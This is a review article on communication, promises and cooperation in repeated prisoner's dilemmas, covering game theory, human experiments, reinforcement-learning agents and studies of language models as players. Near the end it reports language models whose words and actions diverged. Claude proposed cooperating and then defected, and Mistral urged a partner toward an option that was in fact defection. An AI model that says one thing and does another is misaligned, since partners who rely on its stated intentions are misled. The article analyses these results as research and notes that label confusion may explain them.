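# Communication and promise-keeping in repeated social dilemmas among learning agents

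## What messages could change in a repeated dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party is tempted to defect, and may do better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Cooperating means doing what leaves everyone better off if everyone does it, and defecting means taking the private advantage instead. Examples include two firms that would both profit from holding back output, and farmers who share a ditch that somebody has to keep clear. Psychologists and economists have asked since at least the 1970s whether people cooperate more when they can talk to one another. Computer scientists now ask the same about learning agents, whose behaviour changes with experience. Some are programs that train by trial and error, and others are language models that read the history of play before they act.

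Most of the messages in this research are cheap talk, meaning they bind nobody and do not directly affect the payoffs. Many are promises, in which the sender says what it will do. There is a good argument that such a promise should not change anything in the simplest social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma played once. The case for talk begins with how repeated play between the same players affects that argument.

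### A single round

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). As Anwar and Georgalos (2026) set it up in *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment in which people faced a language model, a player earns the following points:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 30 | 0 |
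| **Player plays D** | 37 | 17 |

The temptation payoff is 37, the reward for mutual cooperation is 30, the punishment for mutual defection is 17 and the sucker's payoff is 0. Defecting earns 7 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 17 more if the partner defects. A player who cares only about points therefore defects whatever it expects its partner to do, and two such players get 17 each when they could have had 30.

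Suppose one player announces beforehand, "I will play C," and the other believes it. The believer still earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating, so the belief gives it no reason to cooperate. The announcement doesn't change the speaker's payoffs, so the speaker also still earns more by defecting. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory, Farrell and Rabin (1996) conclude that talk alone cannot get two players to cooperate in this game.

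Talk can be informative even when it is free, as long as the speaker's and listener's interests coincide, so being free is not why it fails here. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant knows her own ability but the employer does not. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can act on what she says. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, since she would make it whatever her ability.

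Even in the friendly case there is a second equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. The employer ignores everything the applicant says, so she might as well speak at random, and because her words then carry no information, the employer is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the speaker benefits from the listener's cooperation whether or not she plans to cooperate herself, so a listener loses nothing by ignoring every message.

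Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that when researchers train agents with a free message channel and none of them use it by the end of training, the agents have correctly converged to one of the game's equilibria. A wider channel would not help. An unused channel is therefore weak evidence of a bug, and it is the expected result in a one-round dilemma.

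*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) provides evidence on how well the argument describes people. Students in Barcelona played a one-round prisoner's dilemma in each of ten periods, each time with a randomly chosen partner. One member of each pair first marked a choice of action on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". Senders named the cooperative action in 71 of 90 cases, but followed through only about one time in ten. Receivers cooperated about as rarely. Farrell and Rabin do qualify the argument, noting that in many experiments with moderate stakes, people act as though they value mutual cooperation beyond the money it earns, so that each wants to cooperate if the other will. If so, the listed payoffs don't capture what the players care about, and a promise has more scope to change their behavior than those payoffs suggest.

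### When the game repeats

The discount factor, usually written δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one, or the probability that a next round takes place. If there is an 80 per cent chance after every round of another one with the same partner, δ is 0.8 and the game lasts five rounds on average.

Suppose both players agree to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect in every round after that, a strategy called grim trigger. A player who breaks the agreement gets 37 points instead of 30 in that round, a gain of 7, but then gets 17 instead of 30 in each later round, a loss of 13. The expected number of later rounds is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4, so the expected loss is 52 points, which outweighs the gain of 7.

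For any other discount factor the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and keeping the agreement pays as long as

13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7.

Multiplying out gives 13δ ≥ 7 − 7δ, so δ ≥ 7/20, or 0.35. If δ is at least this high, players who both follow grim trigger have no reason to stop. Otherwise no agreement of this form holds, because the future losses from defecting are too small to outweigh the 7 points gained.

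But the calculation supposes that the partner really is following grim trigger. A player in the first round does not know that. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, works out what the player should do when it thinks the partner might instead be someone who always defects. With δ = 0.8, the expected totals over the whole game come to:

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects |
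|---|---|---|
| **Player follows grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

Over five expected rounds, two cooperators each earn 30 points per round, or 150 in total. A cooperator who meets a defector earns 0 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 68. The defector earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105. Two defectors each earn 17 per round, or 85 in total.

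In the second table, unlike the first, defecting is not always the best reply. The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, which scores 150 against 105 for constant defection. The best reply to constant defection is constant defection, which scores 85 against 68 for grim trigger. Each player therefore wants to match the other, and both do much better if they match on grim trigger. This makes the repeated dilemma partly a coordination problem, in which it helps to hear what the other player intends to do.

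How much communication helps depends on how unsure the players are. If a player thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, starting with grim trigger earns it 109 on average (the midpoint of 150 and 68), while defecting from the start earns 95. Cooperation is therefore the safer choice, or "risk dominant". For a general δ, grim trigger earns 13δ/(1 − δ) − 7 more than constant defection when the partner plays grim trigger, and 17 less when the partner defects. At even odds, the player should cooperate if the advantage is at least 17, which means 13δ ≥ 24(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 24/37, about 0.65. Anwar and Georgalos derive the same fraction from strategies that cooperate with one fixed probability whenever the two players' last choices differed.

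Andres gives a formula that covers both thresholds. If p is the probability the player assigns to meeting grim trigger, then with these payoffs cooperating is worthwhile when δ is at least

(17 − 10p)/(17 + 3p).

The threshold is 0.35 when a player is certain of its partner (p = 1) and 0.65 when the odds are even. If a conversation leaves the player 90 per cent sure, the threshold is about 0.41. Andres proposes that talk works by raising p, but not all the way to 1. A player who is nearly certain still has to worry about the sucker's payoff, and in his laboratory experiments changes to that payoff affected cooperation both with and without communication.

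The formula also shows how confident a player must be in its partner before it should cooperate. At δ = 0.5, it should cooperate only if it puts the chance of a cooperative partner above 74 per cent, so a promise that raises its estimate from 50 to 80 per cent changes its best choice from defection to cooperation. At δ = 0.8, the threshold is only 27 per cent, and the player should cooperate with or without the promise. In theory, then, communication matters most where cooperation is possible but risky, which in this example means δ between 0.35 and 0.65.

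Most people do not cooperate just because cooperation can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies without communication. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with considerable doubt that the partner would cooperate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so two players who each expect the other to defect will both defect. A message could therefore change what people do even at a discount factor of 0.8, which is above both thresholds.

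Experience also affects how much people respond to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth. People who have played only one or two games may hardly respond to the chance of another round, so researchers who end an experiment on messages at that point risk mistaking inexperience for distrust.

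Communication can also make cooperation harder to sustain. Grim trigger deters defection only if the players carry out the punishment, and once someone has defected, both would gain by agreeing to forgive it. Players who can talk again after every round may expect this forgiveness and so have less to fear from defecting. Anwar and Georgalos note that with these payoffs, some cooperative equilibria survive this kind of renegotiation.

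### Messages that a listener has reason to believe

Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry out the plan once the listener believes the message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

Suppose two colleagues want to eat together, and one says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." The message is self-committing because, if the other believes it, he will go there, and so she will want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because she would not want to send him to Eatery 2 if she planned to go somewhere else. A message with both properties is about as credible as cheap talk can be. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, "I will play C" has neither property. The speaker would rather defect after saying it, and would like the listener to cooperate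 whatever the speaker plans to do.

The standard intermediate case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 7 if the other does too, and 8 if the other hunts stag. The message "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag, the sender does best by hunting stag too. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the message still conveys no information, because a hunter would send it whatever she planned. Even if she means to hunt rabbits, she wants the other hunter to hunt stag, since that raises her own catch from 7 to 8.

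The objection also applies to the repeated dilemma, whose second table has the structure of a stag hunt. "I will cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing at δ = 0.8, since a player does best to keep to it if their partner believes it. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect from the start also gains from being believed, collecting 105 points from a partner who believes the message and 85 from one who does not. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the first round. Farrell and Rabin make the same argument about two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output. The proposer would like its rival to cut output even if it has no intention of doing so itself.

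They allow for one exception, where the punishment leaves a defector sufficiently worse off than if there had never been an agreement. A player who planned to defect would then no longer want the other to believe in the agreement. With the payoffs used here, the exception cannot arise from play alone, because a player who defects gets at least 17 in every round, whatever the other player does. An outside penalty, such as a fine for breaking a promise, would have to make up the 20 points.

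Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but still suspected that talk would help players coordinate in a stag hunt. Charness tested this in three stag hunt games, using the same paper slips as in his prisoner's dilemma. Senders announced the efficient action 95 per cent of the time, and both players then took it in 282 of 315 cases (about 90 per cent). Without messages, both did so in 13 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the payoffs. The same kind of message had predicted almost nothing about play in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the students followed through because they had an incentive to, and not simply because they felt bound by what they had written.

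Other results fit Farrell and Rabin's view less well. Charness reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players announced a plan. In a game like Aumann's, players who had both announced the efficient action took it only half the time. In another version, the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, so nobody could gain by misleading, and such players took the efficient action 96 per cent of the time. Self-signalling does seem to matter, but it is not clear from these two studies why one-way messages on paper worked so much better than two-way announcements.

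Charness found that when senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour moved towards Aumann's prediction, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. Joseph Farrell had anticipated this in 1988. A sender who has yet to choose can still be influenced by having said something that the listener will act on, but one who has already decided to hunt rabbits can only describe or disguise that decision. The order in which an experiment asks for messages and actions is therefore part of what it tests, whether its subjects are language models or students.

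### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In all these games, cooperating is a single move, but outside the laboratory it is usually a pattern of behavior over many actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, proposes a way to study dilemmas of this kind. It starts from a Markov game, a world that passes through a series of states. The agents' actions together affect both their rewards and the next state, and each agent may see only part of the current state. An agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action.

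To find out whether such a world is a social dilemma, the researchers pick out some policies that count as cooperative and others that count as defecting. They let pairs of them play and record the long-run payoffs, which yields a temptation payoff T, a reward R, a punishment P and a sucker's payoff S, just as in the small table. The world is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state onwards, these satisfy

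- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that it also beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R, which Leibo and colleagues call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The numbers 37, 30, 17 and 0 meet all of these conditions, greed and fear included.

Classifying policies as cooperative or defecting is awkward because cooperation in such a world usually comes in degrees, and somebody has to decide where it begins. In Gathering, one of the games in the 2017 study, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy used the beam. Their definition calls for two cut-offs on a measure like this. A policy below the lower cut-off counts as cooperative, one above the higher cut-off counts as defecting, and one between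 them counts as neither.

A later game, Cleanup, has become a common test of cooperation among trained agents. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Five players share a map with a river on one side and an orchard on the other, and each earns one point for every apple it picks. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, stopping it entirely past a certain level. Players can clean the river, but they can't pick apples while they are there. Everyone gains from a clean river, but each player gains most by staying in the orchard while the others clean. Most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Cleanup unless researchers add another motive to the reward, such as a dislike of inequality.

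The promise "I will play C" refers to one move at a known time, so when the round ends, the listener sees C or D and knows whether the speaker kept its word. "I will clean the river" is harder to check because it doesn't specify when, for how long or how thoroughly the speaker will clean. Cleaning takes a sequence of small movements that a player can do well or badly, so a clumsy player who tries hard may achieve less than a skilled one who makes little effort. Each player sees only a window around its own figure, and a listener in the orchard may not see the river at all. The state of the water doesn't show who kept the promise either, because pollution returns while honest players work, and other players' cleaning can hide one player's failure to help. The promise is also never clearly broken at any given moment, since the speaker may still be on its way.

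A researcher who wants to measure a break rate for Cleanup, the share of promises that senders don't keep, has to decide in advance what counts as keeping one. For example, a hundred steps of cleaning in a thousand-step episode may or may not fulfill a promise to clean, and two studies that decide this differently are not measuring the same thing. More specific promises would help. Hughes and colleagues found that both groups of people and trained agents solved Cleanup by taking turns, and a promise such as "I will clean until you come back, then you clean" is much closer to something a partner can check.

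Being able to tell who did the cleaning also matters. In the same study, people kept the river clean when they could identify each other and follow each player's contributions over time, but failed when everyone was anonymous. The players were not exchanging promises, but checking a promise takes at least as much information as tracking a reputation, since a player who cannot tell who cleaned cannot tell who broke a promise to clean. Monitoring can also be unreliable in a matrix game. In the experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler from which Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs, players saw a signal of the other's action that was right nine times out of ten, so a partner who kept a promise would occasionally appear to have broken it.

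### Agents that train and agents that read

Learning agents come to their behaviour in two quite different ways, and a broken promise reaches them differently.

In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will bring, and adjusted those estimates from its own experience of play. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this works when the other agents' policies are fixed but fails when all the agents are learning, because each agent's environment keeps changing. The same problem affects messages, since a signal that reliably preceded cleaning early in training may later precede no particular action, once the sender's policy has changed. The sender earns no direct reward from a free message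 and gets feedback on it only through what the listener does. An agent trained this way learns to distrust broken promises gradually, as its network changes over many episodes.

A language model can adapt without further training by using the text it reads. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, which ran from March to June 2026, used a fixed December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The model responded to the conversation and the record of play, and could react to a defection in the very next round. The experimenters reset it before each of the seven repeated games, so it had no memory of earlier games, while the human players could use what they had learned in them. OpenAI has since released newer models, which the experiment did not cover.

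The boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurry. The agents of Hughes and colleagues have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so a network whose weights no longer change can still respond to earlier events in an episode. When a study reports that agents "learned" to trust a partner, the learning may have taken place over thousands of episodes or within one. The difference matters because only agents that adapt within the episode can trust a partner less for breaking a particular promise.

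The discount factor also differs between them. Trained agents typically have one built into the learning rule, and it applies to each time step. Leibo and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both used 0.99. Although 0.99 implies much more patience than 0.8 over a single step, it compounds to 0.8 over 22 steps and to 0.37 over a hundred. Retaliation that comes a hundred steps later therefore has little more than a third of the weight of immediate retaliation.

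A language model is usually given the discount factor as a line in its instructions, which may not affect its behavior. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents (March 2023 version) cooperated at a similarly high rate regardless of the chance of another round. They also cite a study by Akata and colleagues that found GPT-4 similarly unresponsive. Both models are old, and these results may not hold for their successors. In a later version of the Kasberger study, by contrast, simple reinforcement learners responded to the same economic factors as people, including the continuation probability. Researchers who give language models a repeated dilemma with messages would do well to vary the discount factor without messages first, to see whether the models respond to it.

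## Free conversation before and during play

People who can talk to each other before or during a social dilemma usually cooperate much more than people who can't. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee found in 1977 that groups defected far less after discussing the dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos cite two later meta-analyses, Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) and *Institutions and Cooperation* by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025), as evidence that communication is among the strongest known aids to cooperation. Balliet (2010) also compared talk before play with talk that continues throughout, and found no statistically detectable difference between them.

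In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one conversation before the first round often raises cooperation by about 50 percentage points. Andres measured gains of 48 and 57 points, depending on the sucker's payoff. In a four-player dilemma, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) saw first-round cooperation rise from near zero to almost complete. It is less clear when players need to talk again after the game starts.

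### When people see each other's actions through noise

Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, varied how often players could talk and how well they could see what their partner had done. Participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new partner, with the same payoffs and continuation probability as in the earlier examples. Some could not talk, some could chat only before the first round, and some could chat before every round. Players either knew what their partner had chosen (perfect monitoring) or had only a noisy public or private signal of it (imperfect monitoring).

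Chance affected the payoffs even under perfect monitoring. The experimenters turned each choice into a signal that matched it nine times out of ten, and awarded points based on the signals. Two cooperators therefore earned an average of 27 points each per round instead of 30. A player earned an average of 3 points for cooperating with a defector, 35 for defecting on a cooperator, and 19 when both defected. Over the expected five rounds, grim trigger earns 24 points more than constant defection if the partner also plays grim trigger, and 16 points less if the partner always defects. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if a player thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 40 per cent (16/(16 + 24)), compared with 27 per cent without the noise.

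Anwar and Georgalos recomputed the cooperation rates from the original data, for the treatments in which both players saw the same signal. Without communication, people cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 79 per cent, and chat before every round raised it to 90 per cent. Explicit proposals that both players cooperate accounted for most of the increase. This fits Andres's account of why talk works, since a proposal can do little except make each player more confident that the other will cooperate.

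Dvorak and Fehrler found that, under imperfect monitoring, cooperation stayed stable only if players could talk before every round. Talking helps because false signals of defection are common. If two people cooperate in all five rounds of a game, they generate ten signals, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so in roughly two games out of three, at least one player who cooperated appears to have defected. After such a signal, two players following grim trigger would never cooperate again, but players who can talk before the next round can explain what happened or agree to overlook it.

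Dvorak and Fehrler estimated that when players could talk before every round, between 94 and 100 per cent of them followed lenient and forgiving strategies, meaning that they did not punish every defection and went back to cooperating after those they did punish. However, a player who really defected can also claim that the signal was wrong, and cheap talk gives the partner no way to check. This much leniency is therefore only safe if few people abuse it.

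### When the partner is a language model

Anwar and Georgalos kept the payoffs, the continuation probability and the seven games, but removed the noise and replaced the human partner with GPT-5.2. Their 234 participants took part in one of four treatments:

- 54 people played the model without any chat;
- 72 had three minutes to chat with it before the first round of each game;
- 54 had two minutes to chat with it before every round;
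- 54 played another person, with 40 seconds to chat before every round.

The instructions told participants which kind of partner they had. The next table shows the share of rounds in which participants cooperated, alongside the figures for Dvorak and Fehrler. Because of the noise, levels are not comparable across the two columns, but the differences within each column are informative.

| | Human partner, noisy signals (Dvorak and Fehrler) | GPT-5.2 as partner, accurate signals (Anwar and Georgalos) |
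|---|---|---|
| **No chat** | 26% | 49% |
| **Chat before the first round** | 79% | 84% |
| **Chat before every round** | 90% | 85% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the model by 35 points, and further conversations added less than one. Nearly all of the increase came from the people. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89 per cent of games, with or without chat. People cooperated in the first round of 85 to 93 per cent of games with chat every round but 50 to 65 per cent without chat, so many people who could not chat defected while the model cooperated.

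The effect of chat shrank a little over the seven games, although Anwar and Georgalos describe it as not fading with experience. People who could not chat learned to cooperate more, and in the last three games a conversation beforehand raised cooperation by 29 points.

Participants who could chat every round cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds with the model and in 76 per cent with another person. The gap of about 8 points is on the edge of statistical significance, and in the last three games it shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance. Earlier experiments had often found that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person, which is called a "machine penalty". This experiment found no sign of a penalty when people could talk. It can't show whether there would have been one without talk, because no human pairs played in silence.

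Two features of the design weaken this comparison. The participants who chatted with the model were at Lancaster, while those who played without chat or with another person were at Birmingham. A difference between two student populations could hardly produce a gap of 35 points, but it could produce one of 8. The researchers also gave people paired with the model three times as long to chat as the human pairs, because the model took time to reply. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's data as their human benchmark and concluded that cooperation with the AI levelled off while human pairs approached full cooperation. The direction of the comparison therefore depends on which human data are used, so the result is not yet secure.

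### What rules people seemed to follow

Anwar and Georgalos fitted six candidate strategies to participants' choices to find out how people decided when to cooperate. They assumed that each person follows one strategy with occasional mistakes, and estimated the mixture of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. The sixth candidate punishes a defection for exactly two rounds.

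| Estimated share of participants | Model, no chat | Model, one chat | Model, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Grim trigger** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| **Two-round punishment** | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
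| *Rounds that follow a defection* | *47%* | *16%* | *16%* | *29%* |

The top row shows the firmest result. Without chat, 40 per cent of people seem to have defected throughout, but almost nobody did with any kind of chat.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who could talk every round reciprocated with a human partner but cooperated unconditionally with the model. This conclusion needs more caution. Until somebody defects, five of the six strategies prescribe the same action, so only the rounds that follow a defection help to tell them apart. When people could chat with the model, fewer than one round in six followed a defection. The drop in tit-for-tat from 40 per cent to zero is still statistically clear. The rise in unconditional cooperation from 15 to 40 per cent is not quite significant (p = 0.062), and some of the people classed as unconditional cooperators may never have met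 a defection they would have punished.

### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos also used fixed matching rules to code 3,604 sets of messages, each containing what one speaker wrote in one chat. The rules' coding of the speaker's stated strategy matched the human coding in 87 per cent of held-out cases, a higher rate than the agreement between the two human coders. They report that speakers kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises of conditional cooperation, such as "I'll cooperate if you do", but carried out only half of their threats to punish.

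They present this as a finding about the participants, but the figures do not support that reading, because they pool both speakers and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all the messages in question. All the evidence on threats comes from the treatment with chat before every round, where the model made about 544 of the 558 threats and people made about 14. The model also wrote roughly 95 per cent of the conditional promises in one chat treatment and 98 per cent in the other. In 108 cases a threat followed an actual defection and could be checked, and in 54 of those the speaker did not punish. Even if every human threat was among those 54, the model failed to punish in at least 40 cases.

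Some of these may not have been empty threats. The check covers messages written just after the partner defected and measures whether the writer defected in its next decision. A writer might propose returning to cooperation but warn that it would punish another defection. That message would apparently count as a threat, and if the writer then cooperated, as it had proposed, the threat would count as not carried out.

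The human pairs provide better evidence about human promises. They cooperated after 85 per cent of the 421 messages that contained a promise, so they broke about 15 per cent of their promises. They also cooperated after 78 per cent of their other messages, and the difference is not statistically significant. A promise conveys little in a group where most people cooperate anyway.

Human partners also wrote short messages, typically two words long. Only 3 per cent of these messages stated a rule for the game, perhaps because the partners had just 40 seconds. The strategy estimates suggest that two in five partners played tit-for-tat, though none ever stated that rule. When people had a single chat with the model before play, 21 per cent of their messages set out a rule, compared with 3 per cent when they could chat with it every round. Players with only one chance to talk have more need to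 plan for the whole game.

### Whether later talk had anything to repair

Between people, chatting before every round added 11 points to what a single chat had achieved, but with GPT-5.2 it added only 0.6. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that this is because the model is predictable. It starts by cooperating, does what it said it would and rarely defects first, so there is little need for later conversations to restore cooperation.

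Cooperation broke down in 27 per cent of games with one chat and in 32 per cent with chat every round. The human defected first in 82 and 95 per cent of these breakdowns, respectively. Cooperation needs repair just as much when the human breaks it as when the model does, especially as GPT-5.2 was slow to resume cooperating. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and about six in ten punishments lasted until the game ended. With chat every round, punishments averaged 0.85 rounds, which Anwar and Georgalos read as a sign that repeated talk repairs cooperation. Later talk therefore seems to have repaired some of the damage, but without any visible effect on the overall cooperation rate.

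Noise is at least as good an explanation. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, signals and payoffs went wrong in one case out of ten even when both players behaved perfectly, which gave people something to discuss. The experiment with GPT-5.2 had no such errors. A single chat might therefore have been enough for two humans as well if their signals had been accurate. Balliet's finding that timing makes no difference between people also supports this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need human pairs who chat once and then play without noise, which neither experiment included.

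The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Anwar and Georgalos report that both partners cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds with one chat and 83 per cent with chat every round. Given the spread between participants and the group sizes, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −6 to +10 percentage points. The 11-point gain seen between people, on a slightly different measure, is just outside that interval.

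### Language models talking to each other

When both players are language models, conversation does not reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o (November 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) in July 2025. Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma for one round or ten, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, and in half of the games let the agents exchange one message before each choice. The agents played 4,320 games across three versions of the payoffs.

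Payoffs were penalties, so lower totals meant more cooperation. With messages, Llama 4 Maverick's penalties fell in Arabic and in most of the English games but rose in Vietnamese, where they had been lowest without messages. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but their results support this for only one of the two models, and in only two of the three languages. The clearest benefit appeared over the course of the ten-round games. Llama 4 Maverick drifted towards defection after the first round without messages but stayed more stable with them. GPT-4o drifted towards defection either way.

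Buscemi and colleagues also ran a coordination game, in which both agents want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o coordinated better without messages than with them, although in theory cheap talk should help most in this kind of game. Two agents that speak at the same moment may both insist on their own favourite or both give way. The researchers did not analyse the messages closely enough to show whether this happened.

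Messages got much longer between the first round and the second, then levelled off. In one-round games, pairs of cooperative agents wrote more than pairs of selfish ones, with 361 characters against 278 for Llama 4 Maverick and 296 against 203 for GPT-4o. In ten-round games, this was still true of Llama 4 Maverick, but selfish GPT-4o pairs wrote more than cooperative ones, with 503 characters against 454. Length is therefore a poor guide to cooperative intent. It also varied with language, and messages were generally longest in Vietnamese and shortest in Arabic. "Penalty" and "trust" were among the most common words in English, but a word count does not show whether an agent that wrote "trust" went on to cooperate, or whether the other agent took any notice. Receiving messages also lengthens an agent's prompt, which might alter its choices regardless of their content.

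Talk made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in English but less cooperative in Vietnamese, so a study of this kind needs to test each language separately.

### Apologies after a defection

Players can apologise in conversation during play, but not in conversation beforehand. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate after apologising. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. The study did not include newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, that were available by the time the paper appeared in November.

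The researchers told each agent what had supposedly happened in an earlier round, for example that it had defected while its partner cooperated, but the agents had not played that round. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and chose a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages, both made one more choice, and the trial ended. The partner was always another copy of the same model. Inventing the earlier round gives every model the same situations to respond to, but an agent that reads about its own defection may not behave like one that chose to defect.

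GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and seldom otherwise. After defecting on a cooperative partner and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96 per cent of the time and Gemini 99 per cent, but their partners cooperated only 66 and 46 per cent of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised less consistently. In the same situation, it cooperated in 73 per cent of trials after an apology and 41 per cent without one, so its apologies were some evidence that it would cooperate.

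Mistral Large 3's apologies were a much less reliable sign that it would cooperate. It usually apologised even when its partner had defected on it, and then cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time. After mutual defection, it was less likely to cooperate if it apologised, cooperating in 49 per cent of trials with an apology and 94 per cent without one.

In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take on some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. An agent that planned to defect again would have some reason not to take on the points, so compensation might help identify credible apologies. The table covers trials in which the apologising agent had defected on a cooperative partner and then offered compensation.

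| Model | Offered compensation | Average transfer | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% | 3% |

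Gemini's results give the strongest hint that compensation encourages cooperation. In the eight trials where it paid, its partner always cooperated. In the other 22, it apologised without paying and then cooperated every time, yet its partner defected in 18. The usual penalties in this situation are 0 and 10, so Gemini's average transfer of 5 points split the damage equally, which may have persuaded the other copy. But eight trials are very few, and Gemini chose when to pay. The researchers would have to assign compensation at random to find out whether it causes the partner to cooperate. Claude's results ran the other way, with both agents cooperating in 56 per cent of trials when it apologised without paying and in only 21 per cent when it paid. Giving up points also meant little, since they bought nothing and the trial ended one decision later.

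The messages contain two kinds of mismatch between words and actions, which call for different remedies. In one trial, Claude proposed that both agents choose Option B, the cooperative option, and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude invited its partner to "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was defection, and both did so. Claude followed its proposal in that trial but mislabelled defection as cooperation. Mistral made a similar mistake more often. In all 30 trials of the second experiment in which its partner had defected on it, Mistral apologised, urged that both choose Option A to rebuild trust, and then chose Option A. Its partner cooperated in 21 of those trials and received the maximum penalty.

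Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim that any of this was deliberate deception, and agents that confused the option labels would produce much the same record. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, "A" was the cooperative option. Researchers can easily check for confusion by asking each agent, before it sends any messages, which option leaves both players better off, and by swapping the labels in half of the trials.

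### One conversation or many

A single conversation before play is the sensible default when players can see each other's actions accurately and the partner usually does what it says. With GPT-5.2, it produced nearly all of the benefit and took three minutes per game, compared with ten minutes for a two-minute conversation before each of five rounds. It also encourages people to state a rule for the whole game, a promise the researcher can check against every later round.

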